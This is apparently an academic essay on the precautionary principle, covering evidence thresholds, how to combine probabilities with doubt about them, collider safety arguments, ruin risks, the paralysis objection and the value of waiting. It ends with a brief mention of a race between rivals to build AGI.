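Many defenders of precaution add that the greater the harm, the less evidence people need before acting. On its own, this rule would bring back the problem the threshold was meant to solve, since a sufficiently terrible outcome would justify action on almost no evidence. Hopster answers that the rule applies only once the threshold is met. One of his examples is the fear that 5G telephone networks will cause enormous damage to health. There seems to be no credible scientific basis for this fear, so the size of the feared damage is irrelevant. He contrasts this with the fear that reflecting sunlight to cool the planet could have catastrophic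 side effects. If there are good scientific grounds for taking that fear seriously, even limited evidence should be enough to hold the technology back.

Carter and Peterson ask who decides how great the harm is. An environmental agency may consider the extinction of a species of salmon in Alaska severe, while a company that wants to build there does not. In 2012, a $15 million highway project in Texas stopped for several weeks because a cave spider thought to be extinct turned up on the site. If one person's alarm is enough to lower the standard of evidence, the standard will be low for almost everything. If regulators average the views of all the interested parties, the standard will hardly vary from case to case, because developers always play the damage down and agencies always play it up. This is a real difficulty in cases like the salmon and the spider, but less of one for catastrophes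 that would also kill the developers.

Another worry is that decisions will depend too much on exactly where the threshold lies. Hopster replies that the boundary may be vague but there are clear cases on both sides of it. This seems right if the threshold concerns the quality of the evidence, but less convincing if it is a fixed probability. With a cut-off of one in a million, a government would ignore a one-in-two-million chance of killing eight billion people, even though that amounts to 4,000 expected deaths. It could also approve 10,000 projects that each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and so accept about a 1% chance of at least one catastrophe. A better test is whether anyone can describe a credible way the harm could happen or point to observations that suggest it.

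### How to combine a probability with the evidence behind it

Even people who have a probability need to know how far to trust it. Carter and Peterson imagine an expert who estimates a one-in-a-billion chance that a substance will give a person cancer. If there is only a 1% chance that this estimate is correct, it would be ridiculous to ignore the substance, because the true risk could be much higher. But the obvious way to combine the two numbers is to multiply them, which gives one in 100 billion, so the substance appears safer when people trust the estimate less.

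The alternative is to set separate cut-offs for the estimated probability and for confidence in the estimate. But suppose a regulator ignores a risk only if its estimated probability is below one in a million and she is at least 95% confident in the estimate. She will ignore a risk of just under one in a million if she is 95% confident, but will act on a risk of one in a trillion if she is 94.9% confident. Carter and Peterson conclude that defenders of the principle have no satisfactory way to apply the threshold. They add that if confidence in the estimate matters, then confidence in that confidence might matter too, and so on without end.

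Hopster thinks multiplying is correct as long as people have already chosen the worst realistic outcome and hold it fixed. In his example, the best direct evidence suggests that the North Sea will rise by at most one metre this century. Someone who doubts that evidence should allow for a larger rise, perhaps two metres, and so be more cautious. But once she has settled on two metres as the realistic worst case, any doubt about the evidence for it makes that outcome less credible and gives her less reason to act. In Hopster's view, Carter and Peterson found the result puzzling because they let the outcome get worse as the doubt increased.

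This solves the puzzle only when the doubtful evidence is evidence of danger. If the case for a two-metre rise depends on one model and that model is faulty, there is less to fear. But the cancer estimate is evidence of safety, so doubting it should make people more worried, even though the possible outcome is still cancer.

What goes wrong is that multiplying one in a billion by 1% covers only the case in which the estimate is correct. It leaves out the other 99%. A formula that includes both cases had appeared six years earlier, when Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied a standard result of probability theory to risk assessments:

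P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A is the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. An expert's calculation can supply only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. P(X | not A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

For the cancer example, suppose the risk would be one in 10,000 if the estimate were wrong. The total is then 0.01 × one in a billion plus 0.99 × one in 10,000, or about one in 10,000. So doubt about the estimate raises the total, as it should. The formula also gives Hopster's answer about the two-metre rise, because that outcome is less likely if the evidence for it fails. Whether doubt calls for more caution depends on how likely people would think the outcome was without the doubtful argument. That can be very hard to estimate, but it is an ordinary problem of judgement,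 not a contradiction in the idea of a threshold.

If scientists can say only that the probability of a catastrophe could realistically be anywhere from 0.001% to 10%, Hopster would have people plan for 10%. To judge whether a possibility is realistic, he suggests considering whether scientists understand the mechanism, whether independent lines of evidence agree, how far experts agree, whether anything similar has happened before and whether the system is likely to produce surprises. When the uncertainty exists because findings are preliminary, it calls for more research, but research is unlikely to reduce it soon if it comes from the nature of the system.

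McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, describes a case where even this advice may not help. One precautionary approach is to protect an AI system's welfare if the probability that it is sentient (able to have good or bad experiences) is above some threshold. The philosopher Jonathan Birch sets the threshold at a chance that it would be irresponsible to ignore. But researchers disagree about what would count as a sign of consciousness in a machine, and even about whether a machine could be conscious. McClelland argues that any estimate will have too large a margin of error for anyone to say with confidence whether a system is above the threshold. He doesn't expect research to fix this soon. Refusing to build any system whose consciousness is uncertain doesn't avoid the problem either, because people also disagree about which systems those are.

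McClelland suggests asking an easier question, whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. If it has none, it isn't sentient, whether or not it is conscious. He compares this with colour vision in sharks, which lack the cells needed to tell colours apart. Biologists can therefore rule out that sharks experience colour without knowing whether they experience anything at all. This test can exclude some systems, but McClelland admits that the original threshold problem still applies to the rest. He therefore prefers to avoid building systems with such states.

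McClelland's objection is strongest when the precautions are burdensome. If a range of probabilities crosses the threshold, people can still follow Hopster and use the upper end. They will then protect some systems that don't need it, which matters little if the burden is small. If the burden is large, using the upper end brings back the excessive caution that the threshold was meant to prevent.

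### When a tiny calculated risk is wrong

The possibility of error matters most when the calculated risk is very small. Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe will happen. The formula then gives a total risk of just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. If the report had put the risk at 10%, the same doubts would have made almost no difference.

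One in a thousand is a reasonable, and perhaps low, estimate of how often scientific arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many errors never lead to a retraction. The flaw may be in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which heats the planet from within. The American designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test were experts who understood the theory and knew that the stakes were high. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

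An unknown error could have made a probability estimate of one in a billion much too low but only very slightly too high, because the true figure can't be less than zero. An estimate of 50% could just as easily be too high as too low.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people feared it might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of the same. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions, often at higher energies, and that the Moon and stars have survived them. An influential 1999 analysis used this reasoning to put the risk at less than two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the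 risk the analysis had calculated.

The argument had a gap. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if planets were often destroyed in this way, anyone around to consider the question would still be on a planet that had survived. They corrected for this and put the risk from accelerators at less than one in a trillion per year. The original argument's reassuring conclusion held despite the flaw, which matters when estimating how dangerous a flawed safety argument is likely to be.

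The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was that it would create a black hole. A 2008 analysis by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that the collider was safe. Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would decay almost at once. If it did not decay, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous black holes of that kind. If it were both stable and neutral, it would either grow too slowly to matter or belong to a kind that would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

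Ord and colleagues admired this structure, because each argument covers some of the cases in which the one before it fails. If two arguments are independent and each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But they thought the safety report should not settle the matter. At the time, destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety case was only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without an argument.

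That last figure is the weak point. The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is roughly what a well-informed person would have believed without the argument, and that might have been very low. For strangelets to destroy the Earth, strange matter would have to be more stable than ordinary matter, the collider would have to produce negatively charged clumps of it, and those clumps would have to react with ordinary matter readily enough to grow. If each condition has a one in ten chance given the previous ones, the chance of all three is 0.1%. With a one in 10,000 chance of a flaw, that gives 650 expected deaths, which is below the limit. These numbers are no better founded than the others, but they show that the calculation does not establish that the collider was too dangerous.

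Extremely small probability estimates deserve little weight because nobody can be that confident in the arguments behind them. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a figure has almost no bearing on how safe the collider is. The number of independent arguments and the quality of the attempts to find fault with them are much more informative. Ord and colleagues suggest dividing the experts into one team that assesses the risk and another that tries to demonstrate that a risk exists.

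Critics objected that this reasoning would prohibit everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. Their answer, like a sensible evidence threshold, depends on whether there is a credible mechanism for the catastrophe, which the collider has and the pencil lacks. When there is one, a single reassuring calculation can't bring the risk close to zero.

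### Harms that spread and cannot be undone

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would apply the precautionary principle only to possible ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and leaves it unable to recover. Human extinction is one example. In such cases, they want no one to go ahead without scientific near-certainty that the action is safe. They would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harms that stay local, even large ones.

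One of their arguments concerns repetition. If a gamble has a probability p of ruin and people take it n times, the chance that they are ruined at some point is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a gamble carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, taking it once looks reasonable. After 10,000 such gambles the chance of ruin is 63%, and after 50,000 it is over 99%. Taleb and colleagues argue that whatever justifies the first gamble will also justify the next, so people should treat ruin as if it were inevitable whenever there is a genuine risk of it.

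They also argue that past experience is a poor guide to such risks. Some quantities, such as body weight, vary so little that no single case can dominate the total, but others, such as wealth, have "fat tails", which means that one extreme case can outweigh all the rest. In a closely connected system, a shock can spread and cause extreme losses of this kind. Before the 2008 financial crisis, about two decades of calm data misled analysts. When the risk is ruin, the first clear evidence would come too late to be useful.

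By this standard, Taleb and colleagues would allow small amounts of nuclear power, because its dangers, though serious, are well studied and an accident affects a limited area. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, because these can spread and breed with wild plants, after which nobody can separate them. Traditional breeders also changed plants, but slowly and locally, so a harmful variety would usually die out before it spread, but a modified crop can cover much of a continent within a few years.

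Taleb and colleagues identify two features of a harm that matter, whether it spreads and whether it can be undone. A harm that spreads and cannot be undone doesn't give people the chance to learn from it that a local, reversible one does, which is a good reason to accept weaker evidence for it. But Taleb and colleagues want more than this, and their case for it has several gaps.

Taleb and colleagues treat ruin as infinitely bad, so any probability of it above zero outweighs every finite benefit. But the formula from Ord and colleagues implies that no safety argument can reduce a probability to exactly zero. On that view, people would have to treat a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin as seriously as an even chance, and the pencil would be a problem again. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by restricting the rule to "genuine" risks and treating some dangers as having practically no probability,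 so they also rely on an evidence threshold. They dismiss natural dangers because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations, but this overlooks Tegmark and Bostrom's point about survivors.

The repetition argument shows that people can't keep taking the same risk of ruin forever, but it doesn't rule out ever taking one. A hundred gambles at one in 10,000 carry a total risk of about 1%. If each gamble were instead half as dangerous as the one before, the total would stay below one in 5,000 however long people continued. So the argument supports a strict limit on the total risk of ruin a society accepts over time, which would rule out some technologies and allow others.

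The case against modified crops also moves too quickly from showing that a gene could spread to concluding that it could cause ruin. Taleb and colleagues give reasons to think that an engineered gene could spread widely and be impossible to recall. Such a gene might still be harmless, or might cause damage well short of the collapse of the world's ecosystems or food supply. They say analysts can tell whether a risk is systemic without knowing the specific harm. Analysts may be able to tell whether an effect will spread without knowing this, but to show that it could end in ruin, someone has to describe at least roughly how.

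In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, Read also concludes that people who distrust climate models should be more willing to cut emissions, not less. If the models are unreliable, the climate may turn out better or worse than they predict. Read argues that the worse possibilities matter more when there is little to gain from going on as before and no clear limit to what could be lost. This is a strong reply to people who treat uncertainty as a reason to wait. Like Gardiner's rule, it depends on there being little to gain, and it also depends on Read's requirement that science indicate a real possibility of disaster. Ignorance alone does not meet that requirement, since someone could be equally ignorant about a danger that does not exist.

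### Outcomes that nobody has listed

Nobody can literally meet the demand to deal with every contingency before going ahead. It is hard to prepare for unlisted dangers, and people cannot tell when their list is complete, because nothing about it shows what is missing. Even known contingencies soon produce too many combinations to manage, since twenty conditions that may each be present or absent can combine in more than a million ways. Every safeguard also changes the situation, which may create new contingencies.

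A government that followed the demand would therefore never approve anything. A US presidential commission on bioethics considered this position in its 2010 report on synthetic biology, the design of new organisms. It rejected an approach that "blocks technological progress until all possible risks are known and neutralized" (quoted in Beyleveld and Brownsword), and wanted regulators to assess benefits and dangers before and after a project begins.

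Unlisted outcomes may be a reason for caution even if nobody can prepare for each of them. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin argued this in 2013, in a passage quoted in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026). A regulator might have to choose between an option whose consequences people understand well and one that depends heavily on things nobody has thought of. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that includes only the known risks will underestimate the harm from the second option. The regulator should correct for this, as a builder budgets for unexpected expenses without knowing what they will be.

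To show how large the correction has to be, Dominitz and Manski add one state to the list to stand for everything that nobody has listed. Each state gets a weight between 0 and 1, based on how seriously the decision-maker takes it as a possibility. The weights need not add up to 1, so they are not probabilities. Nobody knows how well each option would do in the unlisted state, but the decision-maker may be able to set limits on how much the options' results would differ.

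Suppose the risky option leads the safe one by 10 when she adds up the weighted results for all the listed states. The unlisted state has a weight of 0.2. If it occurs, the risky option will do worse than the safe one by some amount between a lower limit and an upper limit. She multiplies both limits by 0.2 and compares them with the lead of 10:

| How much worse the risky option does in the unlisted state | Multiplied by 0.2 | Better option |
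|---|---|---|
| At most 40 | At most 8 | Risky |
| At least 60 | At least 12 | Safe |
| Between 20 and 200 | Between 4 and 40 | No verdict |

The break-even loss is 50, since 0.2 × 50 is 10. If she knows that surprises will cause a loss of at least 60, the safe option is better, because 12 exceeds 10. If the loss could be anything from 20 to 200, the safe option might be better by 30 or worse by 6, and the method doesn't settle the choice. So even if she is certain that the surprise will be unpleasant, she can't choose by this method without knowing roughly how unpleasant it will be.

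Minimax regret can give an answer where the weighted sum does not. Suppose there are two listed states and that, after weighting, the risky option is better by 30 in one and worse by 20 in the other. The largest regret from choosing the safe option is then 30. Suppose also that surprises have a weight of 0.2 and that, in a surprise, the risky option is worse than the safe one by between 20 and 200. The largest regret from choosing the risky option is 0.2 × 200, or 40, so minimax regret favors the safe option. If the upper limit were 140, that regret would be 28, and the rule would favor the risky option. The choice therefore depends on the worst surprise the decision-maker allows for, which is what she knows least about. If she sets no upper limit, she will always choose the safe option.

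The weight of the unlisted state is also hard to choose, as Dominitz and Manski admit. They mention a study in which economists modelled how the US Federal Reserve chose among three theories of the economy from 1960 onwards. Two of the theories did not yet exist in 1960, so the economists gave each a starting probability of 1%. They could do this only because they knew which theories would later appear. In 1960, the two theories were part of the unlisted state, and the Federal Reserve would have had no obvious basis for choosing 1% over 10%.

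The method treats the option with the better-understood consequences as the safe one. That option may be a large change from present policy, so the method doesn't favour leaving things as they are. On climate policy, Dominitz and Manski suggest that the safe option may be to cut emissions aggressively, because a gradual approach is more exposed to warming beyond what any existing model predicts.

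The conclusion then depends on whether surprises are mostly bad for the risky option. Bostrom and Ord note that surprises may be good, in which case the lower limit in the calculation would be negative. Dominitz and Manski take the limits as given, so they have to come from another source. The most direct evidence would come from comparing what experts predicted when each technology in some class was introduced with what had happened decades later. Researchers would count the effects that nobody had predicted, good and bad, and estimate the size of each.

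The size of surprises matters more than how many are good or bad. If nine surprises out of ten each bring a loss of 10 and the tenth brings a gain of 200, most are bad but the total is a gain of 110. One disaster can also outweigh many small good surprises. A rare disaster may be missing from even a long record, so a favourable average would be weak evidence about technologies that could cause ruin.

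Such a record would be easy to distort. Scientists and journalists investigate unexpected harms, while people soon take unexpected benefits for granted and forget that nobody foresaw them. The record would also miss the effects that technologies would have had if regulators had not stopped them early. To limit these problems, researchers would have to choose the technologies before looking at how they turned out, and search for benefits as carefully as for harms. They would also need to compare each technology with what people would otherwise have used, since the older method may also have had unexpected effects.

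Knowledge of the affected system can help where records are thin. Bodies and ecosystems have adapted over a long time, so an arbitrary change is more likely to damage them than to improve them. That gives a risk critic some reason to expect bad surprises from a new chemical that persists in the environment, but much less reason to expect them from a new teaching method or bridge material. If she expects bad surprises from every new technology but none from existing methods, the charge of status quo bias is hard to answer without evidence for that difference.

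## When acting and not acting both carry a risk of catastrophe

A critic of a technology may have good evidence that it could cause a catastrophe. But there may be equally good evidence that it could prevent another. A rule against any option that could end in catastrophe would then forbid both adopting the technology and doing without it. This is the paralysis objection, one of the most common criticisms of strong versions of the precautionary principle.

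### Versions of the objection

Manson directed his version, which Turner and Hartzell report, at what he called the catastrophe principle. The principle requires a precaution whenever an activity could possibly cause an environmental catastrophe. Manson compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in the Christian God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. Objectors answer that, for all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe out of fear. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, says that perhaps most people regard this reply as decisive. Manson similarly argues that any precaution could itself lead to catastrophe in the long run, so the bare possibility of catastrophe can't be a reason for choosing one side. This defeats the five-step argument for precaution as it stands, because that argument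 also relies on bare possibility.

Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), criticises a slightly more careful principle. It requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The danger needs some scientific plausibility, but very little. Sunstein argues that regulation usually creates dangers that meet this standard too:

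- People may lose a benefit. Long testing protects patients from unsafe drugs but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them.
- People may switch to something else that is dangerous. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and some substitutes for asbestos also cause cancer.
- People may become poorer, which can damage their health. Sunstein cites one estimate that every $7.25 million spent on regulation costs a life and another that puts the figure at $15 million, though he notes that researchers dispute the effect.

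The last of these applies to any expensive regulation, so the principle counts against both regulating and not regulating. Sunstein objects that the principle gives no guidance at all, not that it leads to too much caution.

In 2005, Clarke applied the objection to calls for halting or restricting research in artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and genetic engineering because of possible catastrophes. He argued that versions of the principle that seem strong enough to support major restrictions lead to contradictory policies, while weaker versions avoid the contradiction but don't support the restrictions. He is right about the Rio wording, which only stops governments from using uncertainty as an excuse. But his argument works only if no usable version lies between the two, and many combinations of harm, level of evidence and remedy are possible.

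### Adding a pandemic to the table

The earlier payoff table, with a possible loss of 1,000, gave holding back a score of 0 whatever happened. Suppose there is also a chance of a pandemic that the technology would stop:

| | Technology is benign, no pandemic | Technology is harmful | Technology is benign and would stop a pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |

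Both options now have a worst outcome of −1,000, so maximin lets the government choose either. This avoids the contradiction of the strong principle, which forbids both, but is no more helpful for deciding. A difference too small for anyone to estimate would also break the tie. If the pandemic were valued at −1,001, the government would have to adopt the technology, and if it were valued at −999, the government would have to hold back, however unlikely either catastrophe was.

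The other rules give an answer. The largest regret from adopting is 1,000 and the largest regret from holding back is 1,100, so a government that follows minimax regret adopts. To calculate expected value, let p be the probability that the technology is harmful and s the probability of a pandemic that it would stop. Adopting is worth 100 − 1,100p and holding back is worth −1,000s, so the government adopts if

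p < (100 + 1,000s) / 1,100

With no chance of a pandemic, the cut-off is about 9%, as before. If s is 5%, the cut-off rises to about 14%.

Paralysis therefore comes from judging each option separately against a fixed standard that every option may fail. When people compare the options with each other, at least one is always acceptable.

Sunstein's example of arsenic in drinking water illustrates the difference. The US government was considering lowering the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10, which would cost over $200 million a year. The change might save as few as 5 lives a year or as many as 112. If every $7.25 million spent leads to one death, the change might also cause about 28 deaths. Both choices could kill people, so the strong principle forbids both. Under maximin, the government would compare 112 deaths with 28 and lower the limit. But this comparison omits another danger Sunstein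 mentions. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency said that the cost of removing arsenic had forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had dug wells with even worse water. If the new limit could cause more than 112 deaths by driving people to such wells, maximin would favour the old one.

### Requiring more evidence

Turner and Hartzell accept Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle but point out that he chose a version with the weakest possible standard of evidence. An evidence threshold would exclude disasters that people have merely imagined, including those imagined to result from precautions.

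They don't think this rescues the principle, because the more evidence it requires, the less it applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for. Requiring little evidence creates a different problem, because people who know little about a danger also know little about how to prevent it. If a government doesn't know how a pesticide harms bees, it can't tell whether to reduce the dose, change the spraying season or ban the product.

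These are reasons to choose a moderate standard of evidence, but no standard can prevent paralysis in every case. Steel points out that the contradiction returns whenever the dangers of the precaution also meet the standard. For example, nuclear accidents and pollution from coal would both meet any reasonable standard. So setting a standard answers Manson's objection, which depends on mere possibilities, but only partly answers Sunstein's.

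Turner and Hartzell also notice a conflict that arises whatever the standard of evidence. The Wingspread statement is meant to protect both human health and the environment. If a modified crop would feed hungry people but damage wildlife, the statement gives reasons both for and against growing it, and people have to decide whether health or the environment matters more.

### Steel's consistency requirement

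The philosopher Per Sandin suggested avoiding the contradiction by judging a precaution only against the danger it is meant to prevent. For example, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection. On Sandin's view, the chance that overuse will produce resistant bacteria doesn't count against the precaution in that context. Steel seems right to reject this. Resistance is a serious and plausible harm, so anyone deciding how doctors should use antibiotics ought to consider it.

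Steel's own answer is to make the principle include proportionality, the idea that the precaution should match the severity and plausibility of the threat. He divides this into two requirements:

- Consistency: the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- Efficiency: if several precautions pass that test, people should prefer the less costly ones.

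Steel gives pre-emptive war as one example. If every version of the precautionary principle that recommends the 2003 invasion of Iraq also recommends against it, then nobody can use the principle to justify the invasion.

In a review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Boyer (2019) quotes a version of the principle that Steel favours, under which people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it can lead to a catastrophe.

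When applied to climate change, the catastrophe principle rules out both carbon emissions and a carbon tax, because someone can imagine the tax wrecking the world economy and starting a nuclear war. The version that Steel favours requires a plausible mechanism for the catastrophe. Emissions meet that condition, since climate change could severely harm many millions of people. Steel argues that the tax does not, because estimates suggest that an effective one would reduce the world's output by 1% to 3.5% by 2050. An economy growing by 2% a year would make up even the larger loss in less than two years. So this version recommends restricting emissions and doesn't rule out the tax.

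Manson objected in a review of Steel's book that this depends on the word "catastrophe", which Steel leaves undefined. Steel doesn't say what makes something an economic catastrophe, or how to compare one with a health catastrophe. A critic of the tax could cite the estimates of deaths from lost income and claim that those deaths are also a catastrophe. Steel needs a reason to reject that claim, such as that the estimates are weak or that climate change could cause far more deaths.

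Research on dangerous viruses is a harder case. Suppose scientists want to modify a flu virus to learn which mutations would let it spread easily between people. An accident could release the virus and start a pandemic. But without the research, a natural strain with the same mutations might spread before anyone had a vaccine. Both choices have a plausible mechanism for catastrophe, so the version that recommends banning the research also recommends against the ban. The consistency requirement removes this contradiction by preventing anyone from using this version to justify the ban, but the government still has no answer about whether to allow the research.

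Steel's requirement can still help the government choose a milder measure, such as confining the research to the most secure laboratories, which would make an accident less likely without stopping much of the work. If this measure could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, it meets the requirement. Clarke's argument therefore seems too sweeping. An intermediate version of the principle can support some restrictions on dangerous research without contradiction, although it may not support a complete halt.

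### When the evidence is unequal

Alan Randall's 2011 work on precaution offers another reply, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Randall argues that Sunstein assumes, without saying so, that any risk at all is enough to trigger the principle and that the dangers of acting and not acting are usually about equal. Most versions of the principle apply only to severe harms, and in real cases the evidence for one danger is often much stronger than the evidence for the other.

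The first part of this reply is somewhat unfair to Sunstein, who does require a danger to have a little scientific plausibility. The second part misses that his objection doesn't depend on the dangers being equal. If both dangers meet his standard of plausibility, the strong principle forbids both options, even if one catastrophe is a hundred times as likely as the other. For that difference to matter, people have to change the principle so that it compares the dangers.

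Sunstein doesn't object to that change, but he thinks it makes the principle much less distinctive and increasingly like an ordinary weighing of benefits against costs. This is only partly true. A government could compare only the chances of catastrophe and ignore ordinary costs, as some advocates of precaution want. It would need to know only which option is more likely to cause catastrophe, and it might choose very differently from a government that weighed all the costs and benefits. This rule has the faults of any rule that puts catastrophe first, but it causes paralysis only if the chances are equal or nobody can compare them.

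A fair comparison of the dangers counts only the risk that depends on the decision. In the virus case, holding back leads to catastrophe only if a pandemic comes and the research would have stopped it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a severe pandemic and, if one comes, a 2% chance that the research would stop it. Holding back then adds a 0.4% chance of catastrophe, not 20%. The research is ten times as dangerous as holding back if its chance of causing a disastrous accident is 4%, but only a tenth as dangerous if that chance is 0.04%. These figures are invented, and in a real case experts might disagree by more than a factor of ten about both risks. The reply would then not settle the choice, since nobody could say with confidence which danger was greater.

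Steel argues from the history of environmental policy that harmful delays have been common and seriously harmful overreactions rare. If he is right, there is some reason to expect delay to be more dangerous than overreaction in similar cases. But Boyer points out that Steel's evidence concerns possible catastrophes for health and the environment, while Steel applies the precautionary principle more widely. The pattern may not hold for a technology meant to prevent deaths, such as a drug or vaccine.

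People can also distort the comparison by counting the side effects of regulation selectively. Steel complains that analysts look only for bad side effects, so their work ends up as arguments against regulation. Manson answers that this is a criticism of the analysts, not the method. Sunstein himself notes that some regulations also reduce dangers they don't target. Limits on burning coal, for instance, can reduce both carbon emissions and harmful smoke.

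### Why the principle seems to give guidance

If the strong principle forbids every option, many people misread it when they think it recommends particular ones. Sunstein's explanation is that they notice only some of the dangers. They take the present state of things as a baseline and, because of loss aversion, care more about losses from it than about gains. Harm from a new technology counts as a loss. But the deaths that the technology could prevent are already part of the present state, so preventing them counts as a gain, and people hardly notice gains that they give up. In the table, they leave out the column with the pandemic. Holding back then looks safe, and the principle seems to recommend it.

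Sunstein adds several other causes. Many people believe nature is benign and danger comes mainly from human interference, yet one study he cites attributes only 25 of England's 1,265 annual cancer deaths from radiation to human sources. People also pay more attention to dangers that come easily to mind, and may ignore how unlikely a frightening outcome is.

The idea of a baseline explains some debates well. In arguments about genetically modified food, the feared harms would be new, while the hunger the crops might relieve already exists. The same idea helps explain why people worry more about a new chemical than about driving, which kills tens of thousands of Americans a year.

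Loss aversion doesn't fit all of Sunstein's own examples, though. The existing arsenic limit was 50 parts per billion. If people had taken the present state as their baseline, they would have seen the lives saved by a stricter limit as a gain and its cost as a loss, so loss aversion should have made them oppose it. Yet Sunstein lists arsenic among the cases where people usually think the principle calls for strict controls. Perhaps they took clean water as their baseline, but then the baseline was not the present state. Loss aversion alone also can't explain why Europeans were more cautious about hormones in beef while Americans were more cautious about mad cow disease, since it presumably affects both groups.

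Sunstein also says that the principle guides only people who overlook some of the dangers. This is true of the strong principle as he defines it, whenever both options carry a plausible danger. But in arguing for a carbon tax, Steel considers the dangers of both options and still reaches a recommendation.

Even where the diagnosis fits, it is about why the principle appeals to people in general. Sunstein supports it with experiments in which people valued mugs and chocolate bars more once they owned them, and with examples from public debates. This evidence can't show why a particular risk critic reached her conclusion. She may have considered the pandemic and judged the technology unlikely to stop it. She may also think that new dangers deserve extra caution because people know less about them. Sunstein grants that such caution can be sensible, though he thinks people often take it too far.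 If a critic has left out the pandemic, others can add it to the table and check whether her conclusion still holds, without knowing why she left it out.

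## Waiting until every contingency is dealt with

A government that can't tell whether a technology is more dangerous than doing without it may prefer to postpone the decision until it knows more. Under the five-step argument for precaution, the postponement would never end, because nobody can deal with every contingency. But a shorter delay may be worthwhile, and economists have worked out how to compare its benefits and drawbacks.

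### What waiting is worth

In separate 1974 papers, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and Claude Henry, explained why people should hesitate before doing something they can't undo. Suppose a company wants to flood a canyon to make a reservoir. If it waits ten years, it can still flood the canyon, but nobody can restore the canyon once it is under water. During those ten years people may learn how much the canyon is worth, and they can act on what they learn only if it is still there. The advantage of keeping the choice open is called option value. Analysts who compare only the average benefits of flooding and preserving leave out option value, so they approve too many irreversible projects. The argument applies even to someone who doesn't dislike risk and simply maximises expected value.

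Suppose a technology is equally likely to bring a gain of 100 or a loss of 60, and nobody can withdraw it after adoption. Adopting it now has an expected value of 20. Waiting one period reduces the gain to 90, because people go without the benefits in the meantime, but it may show whether the technology is harmful.

| What people learn by waiting | What the government then does | Expected value of waiting |
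|---|---|---|
| The truth, for certain | Adopts only if the technology is benign | 0.5 × 90 = 45 |
| The truth, half the time | Adopts unless it has learned of harm | 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 15 = 30 |
| Nothing | Adopts anyway, later | 0.5 × 90 − 0.5 × 60 = 15 |

Waiting is better than acting now in the first two cases and worse in the third. With these numbers, the government should wait if it has more than a one-in-six chance of learning the truth. How much the delay reduces the gain matters just as much. If waiting cut the gain to 30 instead of 90, waiting would be worth only 15 even if the government were certain to learn the truth, so it should adopt the technology at once.

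Waiting once can also be sensible when waiting again is not. Suppose researchers had an even chance of finding the truth in the first period but found nothing. They have now tried the easy tests, so another period has only a 10% chance of success, and it would cut the gain to 80. Waiting again is worth 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 10, or 13, while adopting now is worth 15. A government that insisted on certainty would keep waiting, even though adopting now is worth more.

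Option value doesn't always favour waiting, because delay can also cause irreversible harm. A patient who dies while regulators are testing a drug can't benefit from it later. In the example, the fall from 100 to 90 has to include these losses, and it might be much larger for a treatment that could save many lives.

A government also needs to be able to keep the option open. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, notes that in standard investment theory waiting is more valuable when a mistake would do more damage, but a race can remove this reason to wait. His main case is a race between two rivals to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as AI that can perform every human cognitive task. The winner takes the whole prize, but a disaster would ruin both rivals.

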